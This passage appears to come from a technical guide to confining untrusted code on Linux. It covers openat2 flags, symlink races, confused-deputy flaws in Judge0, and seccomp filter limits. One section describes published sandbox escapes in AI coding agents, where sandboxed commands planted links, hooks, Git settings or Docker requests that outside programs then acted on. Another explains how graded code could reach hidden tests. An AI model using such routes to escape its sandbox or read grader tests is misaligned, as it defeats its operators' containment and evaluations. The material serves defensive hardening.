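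The walk needs a system call for every component of the path, and this version also refuses harmless links that stay inside `/work`. To support them, a program has to read each link, insert its target into the rest of the path and keep track of every `..`. The slides for *Path Safety “in the Trenches”* (Sarai, 2026), a talk by a kernel developer, describe such lookups as "very finicky".

Go's standard library had a bug in a walk of this kind. Its `os.Root` type, which gives a program access to a single directory tree, relied on `O_NOFOLLOW` to stop at links, but the kernel follows a link anyway if the name ends in a slash. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) says that opening `symlink/` on Unix could therefore lead outside the tree. The slash requires the target to be a directory, so an attacker could not use the bug to open an outside file directly, although the Go project warns that opening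 one might be possible in some circumstances. Go versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fixed the bug in July 2026.

### openat2 and its flags

Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which can restrict how a whole path is resolved in one call. The kernel needed a new call instead of new flags for `openat` because `openat` ignores flags it doesn't recognise (Corbet, 2019, *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()*). A program that requested a new restriction on an old kernel would open the file without that restriction and get no error. `openat2` returns an error for any flag it doesn't recognise.

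The restrictions apply to every component, including those that come from links. The Linux manual page's *openat2(2)* describes these flags:

| Flag | What the kernel does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses any step that leaves the starting directory, and all absolute paths and absolute links | EXDEV |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the starting directory as the root, so `/` and `..` can't lead above it | EXDEV if it detects an escape |
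| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses every symbolic link | ELOOP |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Refuses the special links found mostly in `/proc` | ELOOP |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuses to cross from one mount to another | EXDEV |

To see how they differ, suppose that a tool holds a descriptor for `/work` and the machine contains this tree:

```
/home/ana/keys.txt
/work/notes.txt
/work/drafts/plan.txt
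/work/latest -> drafts
/work/out -> /home/ana
```

| Request | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| `drafts/../notes.txt` | Opens `/work/notes.txt` | Opens `/work/notes.txt` | Opens `/work/notes.txt` |
| `latest/plan.txt` | Opens `/work/drafts/plan.txt` | Opens `/work/drafts/plan.txt` | Refuses |
| `out/keys.txt` | Refuses | Looks for `/work/home/ana/keys.txt` | Refuses |
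| `../home/ana/keys.txt` | Refuses | Looks for `/work/home/ana/keys.txt` | Opens Ana's file |
| `/home/ana/keys.txt` | Refuses | Looks for `/work/home/ana/keys.txt` | Opens Ana's file |

`RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` does not confine a path, so a program that needs confinement must combine it with another flag. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits programs that work on a container's files from outside, because absolute links there are meant to start at the container's root. For an agent's file tool, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is usually better because it returns an error if the tool requests an absolute path such as `/home/ana/new.txt`. With `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, that request could silently create a file under `/work`. However, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` also refuses absolute links from one place in `/work` to another, so the user would have to replace them with relative links.

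FreeBSD has had an equivalent flag, `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, since version 13. An earlier FreeBSD flag had a bug that, according to the Linux manual page, made it effectively insecure. macOS has no `openat2`, but the component-by-component walk works there, and the `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` flag makes an open fail if any part of the path is a symbolic link.

### The link-swapping race again

In the earlier race, the tool checked `/work/out/report.txt`, an untrusted process replaced `out` with a link to `/home/ana`, and the tool then overwrote Ana's report. With `openat2`, the tool makes a single request:

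```c
int work = open("/work", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC);
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_WRONLY | O_CREAT | O_TRUNC | O_CLOEXEC,
    .mode    = 0600,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, work, "out/report.txt",
                 &how, sizeof(how));
```

`O_PATH` gives a descriptor that identifies the directory without opening its contents, and `O_CLOEXEC` keeps programs that the tool starts from inheriting either descriptor. The code calls `openat2` through the general `syscall` function because, according to the manual page, the GNU C library has no function for it.

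The untrusted process can make the swap at three points:

| When it replaces `out` | What the kernel does | File that the tool writes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the kernel looks up `out` | Finds an absolute link and returns EXDEV | None |
| While the kernel is in `out` | Continues in the original directory | The original `report.txt` |
| After the kernel has opened `report.txt` | Leaves the tool's descriptor unchanged | The original `report.txt` |

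None of these timings lets the tool write to Ana's file, so repeating the attempt doesn't help the attacker. The kernel also rejects a relative link out of `/work` when it reaches the `..` that would leave the directory. If the kernel rejects a path, it doesn't create or empty the file the path leads to.

The same call handles the kind of link that defeated Cursor's check, one whose target doesn't exist yet, without the tool having to guess where the missing path leads. If `/work/new.txt` points to the missing file `/home/ana/new.txt`, the kernel does not follow the link. If nothing exists at `/work/new.txt`, the kernel creates an ordinary file there.

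Another process could also move a directory while the kernel is resolving the path, so that a later `..` climbs past `/work`. To prevent this, the kernel checks for renames and changed mounts, and returns EAGAIN if it can't confirm that `..` stayed inside. A harmless rename elsewhere on the machine can cause the same error, so the tool should retry a few times and then refuse the request. An attacker who keeps renaming directories can make the request fail but can't use the race to get outside `/work`.

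`openat2` can open or create a file, but it can't make a directory or delete or rename anything. For those operations, the tool uses `openat2` to open the parent directory, then passes that descriptor to `mkdirat`, `unlinkat` or `renameat` with a single ordinary name. To change a file's owner or permissions, it can call `fchown` or `fchmod` on the file's own descriptor. Using the text path again for any of these steps would bring back the race condition.

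### From safe-open to libpathrs

Researchers proposed confining path resolution for all programs, rather than program by program, well before Linux had `openat2`. In *Where Do You Want to Go Today?*, a paper from the 2010 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, Chari, Halevi and Venema counted at least 177 entries for link-related vulnerabilities in the US vulnerability database since the start of 2008. They argued that expecting every application to defend itself was unrealistic.

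The `safe-open` function walks a path one component at a time and checks who can change each directory. It treats a directory as unsafe if its group or everyone can write to it, or if its owner is neither root nor the user running the program. Symbolic links and `..` work normally until the walk reaches an unsafe directory. After that, the function rejects both, along with any file that has more than one hard link.

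Chari and colleagues proved that if a file has a name that only root and the user can influence, `safe-open` won't open it for that user through a name that others can influence. They tested the function on several Unix systems and found that it could work across a whole system without breaking existing software. The tests also exposed several previously unknown weaknesses in system programs.

This guarantee depends on user IDs. If an agent's file tool and the code it runs share one ID and `/work` belongs to that user, `safe-open` treats `/work` as safe and follows links the code creates there. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` confines the tool to `/work` regardless of who owns it.

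Kernel developers had been trying to add such a restriction to Linux since 2014. In 2019, Sarai proposed `openat2` and presented it with a library, libpathrs, in the Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Securing Container Runtimes with openat2 and libpathrs*. Programs in Rust, C, Go and Python can use the library to open, create, link and delete files inside a directory. It uses `openat2` where possible and otherwise walks the path itself. According to *pathrs 0.2.5*, the library works only on Linux, and its developers strongly recommend Linux 5.6 or later. Some of its protections need Linux 6.8.

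The main users are container runtimes, programs that set up containers and often handle untrusted file trees as root. Sarai said in *Path Safety in the Trenches* (2025), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, that the most rewarding attacks on these programs had generally involved the file system. His slides from a repeat of the talk in January 2026 list 14 vulnerabilities with identifiers dated 2017 to 2025, followed by "and so on". Eight were in runc, the runtime used by Docker and many Kubernetes systems. The others affected Kubernetes, Docker, Podman and related tools, and NVIDIA's container software.

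Sarai advises developers to use `openat2` or libpathrs and to design programs around descriptors, because "every pathname syscall is potentially dangerous." After the runc flaws of November 2025, runc's developers began using a Go version of libpathrs to create mount points, but in January they still planned a deeper audit of the remaining path-based code. In June 2026, Sarai reported in *CVE-2026-41579* that a malicious container image with a link at `/dev` could still make limited changes to the host's files. The flaw was of low severity, and runc 1.3.6 and 1.4.3 fixed it.

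### Support in programming languages

Go has offered `os.Root` since version 1.24. A program opens a directory with `os.OpenRoot`, then uses the resulting object to open files by relative path. Links may point elsewhere in the directory's tree, but following an absolute link returns an error. Later versions added most of the missing operations, including renaming files and creating links. Neil warns that operations on paths with many components can be much slower than ordinary calls, and that resolving `..` can also be slow.

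Besides the trailing-slash flaw, Go fixed two smaller ones in 2026. Listing a directory could reveal metadata, such as a file's size, from outside the tree (Go, 2026). OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) describes a race in which changing a file's permissions could affect a file outside the tree. Go had asked Linux not to follow links, but the system call it used silently ignored that request. The same kind of behaviour had led to `openat2`. Programs that use `os.Root` therefore need a current version of Go.

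In Rust, the `cap-std` package's `Dir` type works similarly and uses `openat2` on Linux where it can. Rust's ordinary file functions remain available, so `cap-std` protects careful code from bad paths but can't contain untrusted Rust code.

Python's standard library has no equivalent, but it does have the parts for the walk shown above, since `os.open` and many other functions accept a `dir_fd` argument. `dir_fd` dates from Python 3.3, although Snyk associates this support with 3.11 and later. On Linux, a Python program can use libpathrs instead of maintaining its own walk.

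Node.js has the largest gap because its file functions take paths and have no counterpart to `openat`, so a program can't open one component relative to a directory it already has open. `fs.constants` includes `O_NOFOLLOW` on systems that support it, although Snyk says Node.js lacks it, but the flag protects only the last component. Even Go's `os.Root` is vulnerable to races in programs compiled to run on Node.js. A tool written for Node.js needs a native add-on or a small helper program in another language to open files safely.

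### What can still lie beneath the directory

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` ensures that the path stays inside `/work`. The file at the end of it may still be one that the tool shouldn't touch.

**Hard links** made earlier can give an outside file a second name in `/work`, and the kernel doesn't record which name is the original. Such links can exist without an attacker, because some package managers save space by hard-linking files from a shared cache into each project. A tool that edits one of these files in place also changes the cache.

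A hard link can't cross from one file system to another, so giving `/work` its own file system prevents hard links from there to files outside it. If that isn't possible, the harness should run the code under a separate user ID. Most Linux distributions let a user hard-link only files that the user owns or can both read and write, which protects other users' private files. The tool can also check the number of links after opening a file, as `safe-open` does, but Chari and colleagues point out that refusing every file with more than one link lets an attacker block access to a file by linking to it. To replace a whole file, a tool can write a new file and rename it over the old entry, which leaves the contents under the other name unchanged.

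**Mounts** can make outside files appear inside `/work` without any link. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` prevents this by requiring the whole path to stay on the same mount as the starting directory. But many users deliberately mount data or caches inside their projects, so the manual page recommends making the flag optional unless security requires it. If the harness needs a mount for input data, it can make that mount read-only.

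**Named pipes and device files** have ordinary paths but don't behave like ordinary files. A named pipe connects one process to another, and any user can create one. If the tool opens it for reading, the call waits until some process opens it for writing, so the tool may hang forever. The flag `O_NONBLOCK` prevents this wait. The tool can then inspect the file through its descriptor before reading:

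```python
fd = open_beneath(root_fd, request, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NONBLOCK)
info = os.fstat(fd)
if not stat.S_ISREG(info.st_mode) or info.st_nlink > 1:
    os.close(fd)
    raise PermissionError(request)
```

This check accepts only regular files with a single hard link. When opening a file for writing, the tool should make the same check before it empties the file, so it should leave out `O_TRUNC` and call `ftruncate` once the file passes.

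Device files need a different measure, because opening some devices has an effect by itself, such as starting the timer that restarts a hung machine. Creating a device file normally requires privileges, but a trusted program running as root might unpack one from an archive. Mounting `/work` with the `nodev` option makes the kernel refuse to open any device file there.

**Special links in `/proc`**, often called magic links, lead directly to something a process is using. `/proc/self/exe`, for example, leads to the program the process is running. The kernel doesn't resolve the link's text, so the link can lead out of a container even if its text looks harmless. Corbet describes a 2019 runc escape in which hostile code used one of these links to open the runc program for writing. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` currently refuse magic links too, but the manual page warns that this may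 change and recommends setting `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly.

Even without magic links, staying inside `/proc` is not enough for a program that changes security settings there. As Sarai explains in *how can we make procfs safe?*, such a program must reach one exact file. If an attacker mounts a harmless file over the real one, the program writes its setting, gets no error and wrongly assumes the restriction is in force. Adding `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` detects such a mount. For stronger protection, a program can create a private copy of `/proc` that no other process can mount over. libpathrs' *pathrs 0.2.2* does this when it can, but creating the copy usually requires root.

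### When openat2 is not available

A sandbox may block `openat2` even on a recent kernel. Many sandboxes use seccomp, a Linux facility that allows or refuses system calls by number and simple arguments. With `openat`, the flags are a plain number, so a seccomp filter can allow reading and refuse writing. `openat2` instead takes the address of a block of memory that holds the flags. The kernel developer Christian Brauner noted in a comment on Corbet's article that seccomp can't examine arguments of this kind, so a filter that has to control the flags must refuse `openat2` entirely. Other filters block it because their lists of permitted calls predate it.

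A filter that blocks `openat2` usually returns ENOSYS, the same error as a kernel without the call. Some filters return a permission error instead, which the program could mistake for a restriction on the file itself. The program should therefore test `openat2` once at startup on a directory it knows it can open. If the test fails, it can use the component-by-component walk, but it should never fall back to a plain `open`.

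Older trusted programs may use neither method, and the operator may be unable to rewrite them. An administrator can instead mount `/work` with the `nosymfollow` option, available since Linux 5.10. The kernel then does not follow any symbolic link stored there, whichever program opens the path, so links that the user needs stop working too.

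## How can code reach outside without opening a forbidden path itself?

Path checks and `openat2` restrict which paths a program can open, but untrusted code can escape without opening a forbidden one. The harness may have started it with a secret in its memory, a file already open or access to a powerful local service. The code can also create a symlink or file in its own directory that a trusted program outside the sandbox later follows, loads or runs.

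### Open files and environment variables

If a harness opens the hidden tests and then forks, the child inherits the open descriptor and can read the tests through it. This works even if the child's user ID has no permission to open them, because the kernel checks permissions only when a process opens a file. An inherited directory descriptor can expose more, because the code can pass it to `openat` and look up files relative to that directory, even if the sandbox hides the directory from ordinary paths.

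By default, Python's `Popen` closes every file descriptor above 2 in the child, except those the harness lists in `pass_fds`. HumanEval's harness instead uses Python's `multiprocessing` module, which by default forked without calling exec on Linux until Python 3.14. Without exec, the child keeps the harness's descriptors and a copy of its memory, including any reference solutions the harness has loaded.

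In the earlier example, the program's standard output is a log file, so the program can also erase or overwrite anything already in that file. Each run therefore needs its own log.

When exec starts a program, it puts the environment variables in the program's own memory. Reading them takes no system call, so neither a path check nor a system-call filter can prevent it. The harness therefore has to leave secrets out at launch. It's safer to pass a short list of permitted variables than to copy the harness's environment and remove the known secrets, because somebody may later add a secret and forget to remove it from the copy.

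Even if the code starts with a clean environment, on Linux it can usually use `/proc` to read the environment variables that the harness, or any other process with the same user ID, started with. Deleting a variable in the running harness does not reliably remove it from `/proc`. Command-line arguments are even more exposed, since by default every user on the machine can read them.

The following call gives the program a small environment, its own user ID and no descriptors beyond the standard three:

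```python
child = subprocess.Popen(
    [sys.executable, "/opt/grader/launch.py", answer],
    stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, stdout=out, stderr=out,
    cwd="/work", start_new_session=True,
    env={"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "LANG": "C.UTF-8", "HOME": "/work"},
    user="run1", group="run1", extra_groups=[])
```

The launcher's path is absolute because a relative one would now resolve inside `/work`, where an earlier run could have left its own `launch.py`. The empty `extra_groups` list drops any additional groups the harness belongs to, such as the one that grants access to Docker. Python 3.12.0 ignored an empty list here, but 3.12.1 fixed the bug. Only a privileged harness can change the user ID, and a launcher that needs to join a control group must do so before its user ID changes.

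### Local services

Many background services accept requests through a Unix socket, a local connection point that usually has a path in the file system. A program connects to the socket instead of opening it as a file, so a file tool's path check doesn't apply. The service then carries out the request with its own permissions. An SSH agent, for example, holds a user's login keys and signs with them on request, so code that can connect to it can log in to the user's servers without reading a key file.

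Code can also reach outside by sending requests to a container daemon, the service that starts containers. Anyone who can send requests to an ordinary Docker daemon on Linux effectively has root access to the machine, because the daemon can give a new container access to any directory on the host.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes this problem in three coding agents on macOS: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Their sandboxes denied everything by default and allowed writes only in the workspace and temporary directories. But with network access on, all three could use Docker Desktop to read and change files in the user's home directory.

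The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability:

- Cursor rated it as high severity and fixed it.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to give it a CVE number. It argued that Codex's current permission model blocks local sockets unless the active profile explicitly allows them.
- The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug, because its documentation already described the risks.

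Users who switch on network access so that an agent can install packages may not expect the agent to gain control of Docker as well. But macOS treats a connection to a local socket, such as Docker's, as a network operation, so one setting can allow both. A separate permission for each socket, as OpenAI describes in its current model, makes the choice much clearer.

On Linux, a harness can block access to a Unix socket by running the code under a user ID that has no permission to use it, or by keeping the socket's file out of the sandbox. A separate network namespace isn't enough, because the code can still reach the socket through its path. The namespace does hide abstract sockets, which have a name but no path.

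### Other processes and the network

A request to signal or debug another process identifies it by number, so there is no path to check. A debugger can read and change the memory of the process it attaches to. Some Linux distributions let an ordinary process attach only to its descendants, but this rule does not stop it from reading another process's starting environment. Giving each run a separate user ID protects the harness from the code and simultaneous runs from one another. A process namespace goes further by hiding outside processes from the code.

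Code can make network requests, which specify an address and a port instead of a file. These requests can reach databases and administration pages that accept any connection from the same machine or internal network. On a cloud machine, a request to a fixed internal address may return access tokens for other resources in the account.

Judge0, an open-source service that runs submitted code for education and recruitment platforms, uses the isolate sandbox, which by default gives a program a network namespace with no outside connection. But Judge0's default configuration let a submission request the service's own network. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-29021* (2024), an attacker with sufficient access to Judge0's API could exploit this to run code as root outside the sandbox.

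Tanto Security, which found the flaw, reached Judge0's database over the network and logged in with the default password from the published configuration file. The database held settings that the service later used in commands it ran outside the sandbox. Judge0 fixed the flaw in version 1.13.1. In the setup instructions for that release, Judge0 (2024) tells operators to generate random passwords for the database and the job queue.

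A harness should start untrusted code without a network connection unless the task needs one. If the code must download packages, a proxy outside the sandbox can allow connections only to approved servers. The services behind the proxy still need their own passwords and permissions.

### The confused deputy

A trusted helper, such as the harness or an agent's file tool, is a program outside the sandbox that reads, writes or runs files the untrusted code can influence. It becomes a confused deputy if the code can get it to use its rights to do something the code could not do itself.

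This usually happens in three steps:

1. The untrusted code makes a change that the sandbox allows, such as creating a link in its own directory.
2. The helper performs a routine operation on that directory, such as saving a file.
3. The kernel checks the helper's permissions, finds them sufficient and carries out the operation on a file outside.

The error is letting untrusted code choose which file the helper uses. The sandbox may have enforced all its rules correctly, and the helper may have had permission to use that file.

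### Judge0 and its first patch

Two more Judge0 flaws from 2024 follow this pattern. When the service handled a submission, it wrote a script to the sandbox directory from outside the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2024-28185* (2024) explains that an attacker could put a symbolic link at the script's path beforehand, so the service would follow the link and write to a file elsewhere on the system. By overwriting one of the system's own scripts, the attacker could run code outside the sandbox. OSV lists the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

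Tanto Security reported the flaw on 4 March 2024, and Judge0's developer patched it two days later. The patch ran the service under a less privileged account instead of root, so the service could no longer overwrite root's files. But it still followed links out of the sandbox directory.

To take ownership of the script, the service also still ran one command as root through `sudo`. That command, `chown`, changes a file's owner. It also follows symbolic links, so an attacker could make the service take ownership of an outside file and then overwrite it. NVD's *CVE-2024-28189 Detail* (2024) describes this second flaw as having no impact by itself, but an attacker could use it to bypass the first patch and complete the escape.

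The developer fixed the ownership change on 9 March. A day later he fixed another bypass, which used a script that the service ran automatically. Version 1.13.1, released on 18 April, includes all these fixes.

Tanto Security later wrote that the service could still write to files outside the sandbox, and that the developer preferred not to make major changes to the code. Its researcher, Daniel Cooper, could not find another working attack in the time he had, but SecurityWeek reported that he thought the underlying problem might still be exploitable in other ways.

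The patches removed particular ways of exploiting the misdirected write, but not its cause. The service could have avoided the problem by writing the script to a directory that the submission couldn't change. If the script had to be in the shared directory, the service could have opened it without following links and changed its owner through the file's descriptor.

Buildkite, whose software runs build jobs, describes a similar flaw in a script that changed file ownership as root. The script accepted only harmless-looking paths inside the build directory, but a job could replace a directory in the path with a symbolic link. The engineer fixing it considered resolving the path first with `readlink` or `realpath`, but that alone would still let a job swap in a link between the check and the ownership change.

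### The same pattern in Claude Code

NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* describes a confused deputy in a coding agent. In Claude Code before version 2.1.64, sandboxed commands could create symbolic links to places outside the workspace. If Claude Code then wrote to a path through one of these links, its unsandboxed process followed the link without asking the user. Neither the command nor Claude Code could write outside the workspace by itself, but together they could write anywhere the user could, which might let an attacker run code outside the sandbox.

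To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's context and use it to trigger a command in the sandbox. GitHub scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10.

The file tool can guard against this by refusing to follow links that lead outside when it opens a file. This is more reliable than forbidding code to create such links, which wouldn't protect the tool from links that came with a repository. A ban would also break ordinary projects, because Python virtual environments on Linux and macOS usually contain links to the system's interpreter.

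### Files that outside tools run later

A helper can also be misled by an ordinary file in the right place, because many files in a software project tell other programs what to run:

- **Editor settings** can define tasks, which are commands that the editor runs, sometimes as soon as it opens the folder.
- **Hooks** are commands that run at set moments, such as before Git records a change or when an agent finishes its turn.
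- **Git metadata** can include the names of helper programs. One setting, `fsmonitor`, can specify a program that Git runs to find out which files have changed, so even a routine status check can start it.
- **Virtual environments** contain a project's own Python interpreter and packages. An editor may run the interpreter just to find out which version it is.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, describes seven findings in four coding tools. In most of the findings, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on it. The others involve services or commands that the agent could use directly.

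| Tool | What the agent could write or use | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The interpreter in a virtual environment | The editor's Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git metadata in a directory not named `.git` | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in `.claude` | Cursor's hook runner | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | VS Code task settings | The editor's task runner | Accepted as valid, with lower severity |
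| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox had not blocked | The operating system | Accepted as valid, with lower severity |
| Codex CLI | Arguments to the command `git show` | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's socket | Docker Desktop | Fixed in Cursor, disputed by the other two vendors |

The hook flaw relied on the editor's normal behaviour. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), Cursor could run commands from a workspace settings file at the end of an agent's turn without asking for separate approval. The agent could create this file itself, or it could come with a malicious project. The commands ran with the user's rights and could run again on later turns.

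Git repeatedly caused problems for Cursor. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which an agent could write to Git settings and hooks that Cursor had not properly protected. Git would then automatically run the commands in them outside the sandbox. Version 2.5 fixed this, but a rule that protects `.git` by name can miss the same metadata stored elsewhere. A project's `.git` entry can be a small file that points to another directory, and the later flaw relied on this kind of indirection.

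Claude Code had a related flaw in how it handled worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git repository. According to GitLab's advisory database, Claude Code allowed a worktree named `.git` and let the agent move to worktrees outside the sandbox's context. A malicious repository could combine this with symbolic links and `fsmonitor` to overwrite files in the user's home directory. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

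In the Codex finding, `git show` was on a list of commands that the agent could run without approval, because it normally only displays information. But Git's options can make an apparently harmless command write files or start other programs, so a rule has to check the arguments and current settings as well as the command's name. OpenAI paid a bounty for the report as a high-severity bug.

### How serious are these findings?

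Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository that contained hidden instructions for the agent. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the news site Neowin, reports that Google did not patch the vulnerabilities. Pillar replied that developers routinely trust unfamiliar repositories.

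Both positions can be reasonable, because they concern different questions. Requiring a user to trust a repository does make an attack harder. But the sandbox is meant to limit the damage after an agent has read hostile instructions, so that requirement is a weak reason to leave a hole in the sandbox. Users also usually say whether they trust a folder only once, when they first open it, and the agent may add executable settings later.

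Pillar sells software that monitors what happens to files written by agents, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as widespread. But the flaws themselves are well supported, since Cursor published advisories for three of the four findings that affected it and Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid. It's less clear how often attackers use such flaws. CVELogic gives CVE-2026-26268 a low exploitation probability of 0.48%, but this is a statistical forecast rather than a count of attacks.

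### Collecting results

A grader should stop every process from a run before touching the output. A suitable order, given in the documentation for ucw.cz's *isolate*, is to prepare the directory, run the program and then fetch the output. If the grader compiles an answer before running it, untrusted input has influenced the directory by the time the compiler finishes. The grader should then copy the compiled program to a fresh directory, or treat the old one as an untrusted location for every later write.

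The harness still needs to open files in a link-safe way, because the untrusted code may have left links behind, and it should limit how much it reads. Common copying functions can also follow links. Python's `shutil.copytree` copies the contents of linked files by default, so if a student's program leaves a link to the hidden tests, the grader could copy the tests into the results it returns to the student. Setting `symlinks=True` copies the links themselves, but a later program might follow them.

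### Keeping configuration read-only

The sandbox should make files that control outside programs read-only to the code, including editor settings, hooks, Git's configuration and virtual environments. An agent then can't install packages into those virtual environments, or record a commit if all of `.git` is read-only. The user can give the agent a disposable environment inside the sandbox and have a trusted tool make the commit afterwards, with hooks turned off.

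A sandbox that protects only existing files lets code create the missing ones. Another advisory in GitLab's database describes how Claude Code's Linux sandbox protected one settings file but not `.claude/settings.json` if that file was missing at startup. Code in the sandbox could create the file and add hooks, which ran with the user's ordinary rights when Claude Code restarted. A sandbox can avoid this by making the whole settings directory read-only, or by keeping the active settings outside the workspace.

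Because any list of sensitive filenames may be incomplete, the programs that read these files need restrictions too. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helpers under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and limiting automatic searches that execute programs from the workspace. They also recommend asking for approval when an agent creates or changes anything the host will run automatically, and recording whether a file came from the user, the repository or the agent. These measures are still needed when the agent runs in a virtual machine if the host's editor opens a folder shared with that machine.

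### Treating output as untrusted

Any file the sandboxed code wrote is still untrusted after the code stops. If a grader runs its tests outside the sandbox in the same directory, the test program may load a configuration file that the answer created. Python may also import a file from that directory instead of the standard module with the same name. The grader should run the tests in a new sandbox, with its own copies of the tests and their settings, and take only the expected answer files from the old directory.

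Even a results file can be dangerous if its format allows code to run when the harness loads it. Python's `pickle` format does, and the queues and pipes in `multiprocessing` use it to pass objects between processes. A harness that receives such an object from an untrusted program may therefore run code chosen by that program, with the harness's own permissions. JSON is safer because an ordinary parser produces only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists. The harness should still limit the file's size and check each value before using it.

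## What do system-call filters and kernel file rules add?

Besides resource limits, a launcher on Linux can apply two kernel restrictions before it calls exec. Seccomp filters system calls, and Landlock restricts a process's access to files and some other resources. Neither requires root privileges to apply.

### Installing a seccomp filter

Strict mode is the simplest form of seccomp. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a thread in this mode may only read and write descriptors it already holds, return from a signal handler and exit. The kernel kills it if it makes any other system call. The thread can still block every signal except SIGKILL and SIGSTOP, so an alarm like the one in HumanEval's harness can't reliably stop it. A hard CPU limit can, because the kernel enforces it with SIGKILL.

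Python can't even load a library in strict mode, so harnesses normally use filter mode:

1. The launcher sets `no_new_privs`, a mark that prevents a process from gaining privileges through exec. If the code later runs `sudo`, for example, `sudo` starts without root's rights.
2. The launcher gives the kernel a filter, a short program in the instruction format of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which was designed for sorting network packets. Libraries such as libseccomp can generate it from a list of calls.
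3. The launcher calls exec. The filter stays in force and also applies to every process that the code starts.
4. Before carrying out any system call, the kernel runs the filter and follows its verdict.

The filter has to allow exec, because the launcher's own last step is an exec call. The untrusted code can then use exec too.

The kernel accepts a filter only from a process that has set `no_new_privs` or holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Otherwise, a user could install a filter that makes the call for giving up root report success without doing anything, then start a privileged program under it. The program would keep running as root, with no error to show that it had failed to drop its privileges.

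### What the filter sees and decides

For each call, the filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. A filter for a grader might work like this:

```
if the architecture is not x86-64:          kill the process
if the number carries the x32 mark:         kill the process
if the call is read, write, close, openat,
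   mmap, execve, exit_group, ...:           allow
if the call is clone, and its flags
   ask for no new namespaces:               allow
otherwise:                                  fail with ENOSYS
```

The first line is necessary because a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine usually also accepts 32-bit calls, which are numbered differently. Call number 5 returns information about an open file in the 64-bit numbering but opens a file in the 32-bit one. A filter that checks only the number could allow one when only the other was intended. A third convention, x32, has the same architecture value as ordinary 64-bit calls, but the x32 mark distinguishes it.

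The filter can return any of these verdicts, from the strictest to the most permissive:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process as if with SIGSYS |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the calling thread, which may leave the process in a corrupt state |
| `TRAP` | Skips the call and sends SIGSYS, which the program can catch |
| `ERRNO` | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chooses |
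| `USER_NOTIF` | Suspends the call and asks a supervising process what to do |
| `TRACE` | Asks an attached debugger, or returns ENOSYS if there is none |
| `LOG` | Records the call and carries it out |
| `ALLOW` | Carries out the call |

A process can add more filters if the existing ones permit it. The kernel then runs all of them on every system call and applies the strictest result, so a new filter can't allow a call that an earlier one blocks.

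Killing the process makes a violation easy for a grader to recognise. The `run` function in the earlier example would return −31 on most Linux machines, because SIGSYS is signal 31. Returning an error is less disruptive to harmless programs, which often try an optional feature and continue without it.

### Why a filter can't enforce a path rule

Suppose the code asks to open `notes.txt` for reading, relative to a directory it has open as descriptor 3. On x86-64 the filter receives:

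| Field | Value | What the filter can determine |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 257 | The call is `openat` |
| First argument | 3 | The descriptor's number, but not which directory it refers to |
| Second argument | 0x7ffd5a3c1e40 | Where the path is in memory, but not its text |
| Third argument | 0 | The request is only for reading |

The second argument is a pointer to the path in the process's memory, and BPF filters can't follow pointers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction protects filters from the check-to-use races that are common in other tools for intercepting system calls. If a filter could read the path, another thread could overwrite it after the filter had approved it and before the kernel used it. Because a seccomp filter can't read the path, it can refuse all opening of files, or all opening for writing,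 but it can't tell `/work` from `/home/ana`.

A system-call filter can refuse all internet sockets, because the call that creates a socket takes the type of network as a plain number in its first argument. But the address to connect to is passed through a pointer, which the filter can't follow, so it can't allow one server and refuse the rest.

Newer calls tend to pass more of their arguments through pointers. `openat2` passes its flags this way, as does `clone3`, which starts processes and threads. The older `clone` takes its flags as a number, so the filter above can allow new threads while refusing new namespaces (private views of system resources). The filter can't make that distinction for `clone3`, so it has to refuse the call entirely. It should return ENOSYS, the error for a call that doesn't exist, because C libraries then fall back to `clone`. If it returns a permission error instead,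 a program may be unable to start any threads.

### Asking a supervisor instead

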